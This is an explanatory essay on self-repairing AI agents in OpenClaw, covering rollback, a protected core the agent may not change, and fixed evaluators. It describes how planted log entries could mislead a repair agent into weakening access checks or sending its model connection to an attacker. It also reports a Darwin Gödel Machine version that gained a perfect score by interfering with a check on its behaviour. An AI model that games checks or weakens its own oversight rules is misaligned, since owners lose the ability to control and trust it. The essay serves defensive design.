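OpenClaw's developers once let an AI agent repair a new version's files before it went live. According to an older edition of OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*, this "unattended repair" began when the new version failed its checks, and the old Gateway stayed in service in the meantime. The agent worked on disposable copies of the settings and data, and the updater then reran the failed check. If the repair depended on a changed setting, the updater did not apply that change to the real installation and reported the settings involved to the owner. On installations built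 from source code, a new version with altered source files also failed.

The same repair could start after the switch, if the new version failed and the updater couldn't go back. The agent then worked on the live installation. It had at most three turns, ten minutes in total and 40 tool calls per turn, and it had to stop if a turn brought no improvement. Its instructions forbade it to:

- change passwords, keys or other login data
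- delete data
- install packages outside the installation it was repairing
- start, stop or restart the Gateway

The updater kept the power to activate a version, restart the Gateway and roll back. After each turn it could start or restart an unhealthy Gateway once and repeat the checks. If they passed, the update counted as a success.

This does divide the powers, but it doesn't add a separate decision about the agent's work. The updater restarted into whatever the agent had written, as long as it passed checks designed to detect a Gateway that doesn't start. A model misled by a log entry could have weakened an access check in the program and still passed. The rules on settings and source code would have caught some such changes before the switch. After the switch, the agent was working on the live installation.

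The developers have since moved the model out of the update. OpenClaw now completes its checks, the switch and any rollback without a model, and repairs begin only after the update has ended. Updaters as recent as version 2026.9.4 may still request a model repair during the update, but the new version returns a response that it is unavailable.

An owner can still request a repair with `openclaw triage --run`. The agent gets one turn of up to five minutes and doesn't ask for approval, because the owner's request counts as permission. Its instructions still forbid it to restart the Gateway. OpenClaw's file tools confine the agent to the installation, but only the prompt restricts ordinary commands, which run without a sandbox. A model that didn't follow its instructions could therefore run the restart command. An owner can prevent this by forbidding such commands outright, but OpenClaw then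 refuses to run this repair and suggests an outside coding agent.

Outside agents keep their own approval settings, though the triage prompt includes an instruction to investigate before restarting or rolling back anything. One of them, Kimi Code, approves its own actions when triage starts it, and OpenClaw prints a notice of this beforehand. OpenClaw thus controls restarts with ordinary code during an update and largely with a prompt afterwards. This account comes from the developers' documentation, which contains no measurements of how often the agents comply.

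### Data that the old code can't read

Restoring OpenClaw's old program doesn't reverse a migration of its databases to a new format, so the old program may be unable to read them. OpenClaw also warns that changing the version number stored with the data doesn't undo the migration.

The updater therefore compares the database formats before it restores the old version. It refuses to go back if a format has changed or if it can't tell. It also refuses if the owner has edited the settings since the switch, because a rollback would erase that edit. When it refuses, a person chooses the version instead of ordinary code. A new version that can still be reached may stay in service while somebody looks for the fault, but a Gateway that has stopped and hasn't passed its checks should stay off.

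The remaining way to return to the earlier version is to restore a full backup made before the update. The backup has to contain the matching program version, the settings and all the databases from the same moment, and restoring it discards every conversation since. The updater automatically keeps a copy of the settings but doesn't make a full backup, so the owner has to make one before updating.

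OpenClaw automatically restores earlier copies of the databases only when the Gateway was off while the updater made the copies, nothing has written to the databases since, and the new version has never started. The conversion's own writes count, so automatic restoration mostly covers conversions that failed before they changed anything.

OCM, a separate tool for managing OpenClaw installations, goes further by taking a snapshot before each upgrade. If the service can't start afterwards, OCM restores both the snapshot and the previous version by default. This undoes any migration and loses few messages, because the service has had little time to collect new ones. It can't help with a fault that appears a day later, when restoring the snapshot would lose many more. OCM can also try an upgrade on a clone of the installation first.

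A migration also makes the checks less independent. The installed updater runs the early stages, so a new version can't change the rules for its own trial. After a migration, however, the new version runs the final verification and writes the report, presumably because the old one can't read the converted data. A fault in the new version could then affect the test as well as the program.

Developers can avoid much of this by changing the format over two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second release fails, the first can still read everything, so the owner can go back one release, but not two, without losing data.

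## Repairs to the repair agent itself

When a repair agent changes its own installation, it may break something it needs to finish the repair, such as its connection to the model. Keeping an earlier release helps only if something is still able to restore it. The agent may also weaken a rule that limits it, such as the requirement to ask before changing a setting.

A broken model connection is a reliability problem that somebody soon notices because the agent stops working. Weakening a rule creates a problem of authority, which can go unnoticed for months because an assistant that no longer asks for a password, for example, still answers every message.

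A broken model connection and a weakened rule need different remedies. Ordinary code can test a new connection with a real request and restore the old one if no reply comes. A similar test won't detect a weakened rule, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. The owner must either forbid the agent in advance from changing the rule or judge each change.

Some changes cause both problems. Suppose the agent concludes from a planted log entry that its model has moved to a new address. If nothing responds at that address, the agent loses its model. If an attacker runs a model there, the agent gets a reply and passes the test, and the attacker's model then makes the agent's next decisions.

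### What belongs in the protected core

The protected core consists of the parts of a system that its repair agent may not change. The drawback of protecting a part is that somebody else has to repair it. When deciding whether to protect a part, an owner can consider what might happen if the agent could change it, and which faults would have to wait for somebody else if it couldn't.

| Candidate | If the agent may change it | If it may not |
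|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | One bad edit can end the repair or send private conversations to a stranger's server | It can't replace a model that its maker has withdrawn |
| Credentials | It can lock itself out or switch to a more powerful account | It can't replace an expired key |
| Permission and approval rules | It can remove the need for approval | It can't correct a rule that blocks a good repair |
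| Tests | It can make a bad repair pass | It can't correct a test that rejects good repairs |
| Logs | It can erase the evidence of its mistakes | It can't clear a log that has filled the disk |
| Supervisor | It can prevent its own restart or choose which code starts | It can't correct a wrong start command |
| Recovery path | It can break the path without anyone noticing until an emergency | It can't keep the path up to date |

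Permission and approval rules most need protection from the agent's changes, because an agent that can change them effectively has every permission it could give itself. The other limits therefore depend on these rules. Leaving an overly strict rule in place does less harm than letting the agent change it, since the agent can report the refusal and a person can loosen the rule.

The owner can let the agent add tests and log entries without letting it change existing ones. The agent could then turn each failure it repairs into a new test while the old tests still apply. A person should review the new tests, since a wrong one would block later repairs. Ordinary code can delete the oldest log entries so that the logs don't fill the disk. OpenClaw, for example, keeps the latest 50,000 records in each of two change histories, according to its November documentation. It stores them in a database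 on the owner's machine, where an assistant with unrestricted shell access could probably alter them, so a copy on another machine would be safer.

Credentials allow a similar compromise. When a user pastes a new key into the chat with OpenClaw's built-in agent, OpenClaw saves it as a new entry and keeps the old one in case the new key is wrong.

An agent can also disable a recovery path without modifying it. OpenClaw's rescue mode works only when ordinary assistants can run any command without asking and no sandbox is active. An agent that required approval for commands or turned on a sandbox, perhaps on sound security advice, would also disable rescue mode. The protected core therefore has to include the settings its parts depend on, or the software has to warn the owner before changing them.

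A list of protected settings also has to apply to every tool that can change them. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001*, an entry on a security flaw, OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20 did not protect some of the owner's settings from changes by an agent, including the rules for the sandbox, plugins and Gateway access. A model misled by planted text could make lasting changes to these settings if it had access to a settings tool meant for the owner.

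### OpenClaw's exclusions

In August, OpenClaw's developers gave the built-in agent a protected core built mainly around its connection to the model. According to OpenClaw's documentation from that month, the agent could not use its general settings operation to change:

- keys, logins and other stored secrets
- the definitions of the companies and models that OpenClaw could connect to
- the default model, or the model settings of the assistant whose connection the agent was using
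- the plugin behind that connection
- `$include`, which brings in a second settings file and might otherwise have offered a way around the other exclusions

The agent could still switch the default to another model that the owner had already set up, because OpenClaw tested that change before saving it. With the user's approval, it could also change other assistants' model settings. A mistake in those settings might stop another assistant from responding but would leave the repair agent running.

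These exclusions dealt mainly with reliability and secrets. They didn't cover the Gateway's login rules and, according to the same description, the agent could also propose changing whether assistants had to ask before running commands. Only the user's judgement of each request protected those rules.

The August agent also couldn't run the repairs in `openclaw doctor`. One repair OpenClaw describes could affect the agent's model connection, because it replaces outdated OpenAI model names throughout the settings and clears old records that tie conversations to a particular program. Other repairs can change the service manager's configuration or close terminal programs when the Gateway is responding poorly. The built-in agent runs in the same kind of terminal program, so one of these repairs might end the session that started it.

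Many of `doctor`'s repairs have little to do with the model. According to OpenClaw, the command also repairs the layout of files on disk, scheduled jobs and damaged session records. Excluding the whole command is simple and leaves few gaps, but it sends the user to a terminal even for repairs that couldn't affect the agent. The developers could instead offer the unrelated repairs as separate typed operations. They would then have to decide whether each new repair could affect the agent, and a wrong decision could bring back the original problem.

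### What the change of design gained and lost

Crestodian, the June version of the agent, could run without a valid settings file or a model. In the hypothetical port failure, the owner could probably have opened Crestodian at the machine, typed `config set gateway.port 19001` and approved the change.

According to OpenClaw's June manual, Crestodian could also uninstall a plugin or run `doctor` repairs with approval, even if its own model connection depended on the result. A mistake that broke this connection did less harm than it would have done to the August agent, because the user could still type the exact command that restored it.

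In July, OpenClaw's developers routed every message to a model if one was available and kept exact commands as a last resort. They acknowledged in that month's documentation that the agent's limits had a gap, because a model running inside Claude Code or Gemini CLI kept that program's own tools for reading files and running commands. With OpenClaw's default settings, Claude Code ran without its usual permission checks. The typed operations were an approved way to change the settings, but a misled model could still edit the files directly.

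The August design closed this gap by accepting such programs only if OpenClaw could switch off their tools. It also required a working model, so every session began with a tested connection, and the agent could no longer cut that connection with a `doctor` repair. But owners could not use the agent when the settings file was invalid or the model was unreachable, which is when many of them would want its help.

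For a simple fault such as the bad port, this loss is small because `doctor` also works without a model. The loss matters more when the fault is outside `doctor`'s fixed list of repairs. When its usual model was unavailable, Crestodian could use Claude Code or Codex to interpret a loosely worded request if the owner had installed either one. In August, the owner first had to get a model working through guided setup. Setup tries the configured model and then others available on the machine. It saves a connection only after getting a real reply, and a failed attempt leaves the settings unchanged.

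The developers' documentation describes both designs but gives no repair rates, so it doesn't show which works better. An owner with a spare model and little technical skill might prefer the August version, while someone who knows the commands and often works offline would lose more from it.

By November, OpenClaw's documentation no longer included the list of excluded settings. The developers still excluded `doctor` repairs and the removal of the plugin behind the active model connection. This suggests that they have lifted the other August exclusions. If they have, the agent can now make a user-approved change that breaks its own connection, because the general settings operation doesn't test the model or its key. But the exclusions may remain in the code without appearing in the documentation.

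Other changes in November made the model connection easier to repair from outside the agent. An owner can connect another model company in OpenClaw's settings screen without stopping the system, and the current model stays in use until the owner chooses to switch. The developers also protected the rule that only the owner can widen an agent's standing permission to make changes, either directly or by approving the exact change.

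### An agent that rewrites its own code

Researchers have also built agents that change much more of themselves than OpenClaw's does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, present a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead:

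1. The system picks a version of the agent from an archive. It favours versions that score well and have produced few working successors.
2. That version reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. It discards any version that doesn't run or can no longer edit code, and adds the others to the archive.

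The first version could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the result from 14.2% to 30.7%. One of the system's changes was an editing tool that replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once, a rule Seifert also used in his pipeline agent.

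Self-modification seems to have contributed to these gains. When the researchers had the first version do all the rewriting, progress tapered off early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 59.5% of the tasks with the best version and 19% with the original. But OpenAI has since found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate tools on such benchmarks.

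The agent couldn't change the language model or the rules for choosing versions and keeping them in the archive. It ran in a sandbox with a time limit, and the researchers monitored its performance and recorded every change. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but in a separate experiment one version earned a perfect score by interfering with a check on its behaviour instead of correcting the behaviour. The researchers suggest exploring a protected core that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

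If a new version can't edit code, the system discards it and its parent remains available in the archive, so a broken version does little harm. An OpenClaw owner usually has only one installation and uses it daily, so the closest equivalent is testing changes on a copy.

The archive also protects against versions that still run but work badly. In another comparison, the researchers kept only the latest version that could still edit code. A poor change then became the starting point for all later ones, and the agent made less progress. A repair agent that always returns to the last version that started successfully has the same weakness. Its owner should keep several older versions and record how well each one worked.

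### Keeping the evaluator fixed

Other research systems let agents change even more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as using "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program while it runs. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

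Changes of this kind take effect without a restart, so a deployment system that checks new versions before starting them couldn't reject these changes. Limits on such an agent have to work while it runs, for example through its account permissions or a sandbox that it can't alter.

The more of itself an agent can change, the more its owner depends on an evaluator that the agent can't change. Cao and colleagues used an independent evaluator in a recent study of programs that stop working when their environment changes, although the agent in the study rewrote a separate task program, not itself. The evaluator scored each repaired program on trials that the agent hadn't used while making the repair, and the agent's own opinion of its work didn't affect the scores. Cao and colleagues report that the repaired programs for the game Seaquest kept 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before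 the repair. In the server task, the same evaluation method showed that two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, usually failed to repair their programs.

A fixed evaluator still selects only for what it measures. During development, Cao and colleagues kept a new version of a program only if it did the task better, and didn't reward reliable checks. Over three generations of programs for the server task, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 95% to 79% and then to 64%, which was still most of them. An evaluator that measured only whether an assistant answered messages would likewise give the agent no reason to leave the access rules alone.

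A change to a repair agent might fix today's fault but make the next repair harder, and a test of the new version alone could miss this. The survey describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which looks further ahead by choosing among versions of an agent based on how productive their whole lineages are.

### Who repairs the repairer

Every part in the protected core needs a repairer other than the agent. If that repairer is another agent, it has its own model connection, credentials and rules, which can also fail. A third agent could repair the second, but it would need a repairer too.

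For reliability, a second agent may still be worth having. Suppose each agent fails to repair 10% of the failures it meets, and a further cause, such as the loss of a machine they share, disables all of them in 2% of cases. If their other failures are independent, the share that *n* agents leave unrepaired is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ.

One agent leaves 11.8% of failures unrepaired, two leave about 3% and three leave about 2.1%. The third agent therefore repairs less than one more failure in a hundred, and adding further agents cannot bring the figure below 2%. An owner with two agents would do better to run them on separate machines and models than to add a third. Sentry's outage in February, which also stopped the company's automatic repairs, shows how one fault can disable both a service and its repairer.

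A second agent can safely restore the first one's model connection from a recorded copy, but it doesn't solve the problem of authority, because the two agents may be able to widen each other's permissions. Both agents' rules must therefore be kept where neither agent can change them.

Work on reliable software offers an alternative to adding agents. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises a paper of the same name by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Dividing resources among different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. Sha proposed a simple, reliable component that keeps the critical functions going when the complex parts fail.

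Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, the design in Sha's 2001 paper. A complex part normally does the work. A simple check examines the result, and if the result fails, a well-tested fallback takes over. This way, the system gains the features of the complex part and keeps the safety of the fallback.

For example, a system can pair a fast sorting program, which may be complicated enough to contain errors, with a slow one simple enough to prove correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, the system sorts the original list again with the slow program. For 1,000 items, a good fast method needs roughly 10,000 comparisons and a simple slow one can need about 500,000, but checking the order takes only 999. Whoever wrote the fast program, errors in it can slow the system down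 but can't make it return a wrong list.

A self-repairing agent would be complex, but its fallback could be a small program that restores the last recorded version. Ordinary code can't determine in general whether a repair is correct, but it can check some important properties. For example, the program can send the assistant a test message and compare the protected settings with a recorded copy. If a repair has changed any of those settings, the program can reject it without evaluating the agent's reasons for the change. Part of the authority problem can therefore be handled by a simple comparison, provided the protected core is clearly defined.

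The check must compare the real settings with the recorded copy before the new version starts, because a rollback can't recall private messages that have already been sent. It must also run under an account that the agent can't use, or the agent could edit both the settings and the recorded copy.

A fallback can fail too, and it usually does less than the system it replaces. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for the chance that a part works without failure for a time *t*, when its failure rate *λ* is constant:

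*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

If a fallback fails on average once in 1,000 hours, it has a 99.2% chance of lasting an eight-hour night but only about a 49% chance of lasting 30 days, so the owner still has to get the main system repaired. Somebody also has to maintain the fallback, because a change in the data format could leave it restoring a version that can't read the data.

To be reliable, the chain of repairers only needs to end at a program that is simple enough to test thoroughly and that somebody does test. But final authority must still rest with a person who is entitled to decide what the agent may do. A program can enforce the rule that only the owner may widen the agent's permissions, but it can't decide whether widening them is a good idea.

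A person may also be unable to repair the agent. They may be asleep or lack the skill, and they may end up asking the broken agent's replacement what to do. The same failure can also lock them out, for example if the agent manages the password they need to log in to the machine. An owner can find such problems in advance by switching off the agent and its model, then trying to restore the last working version from written instructions.
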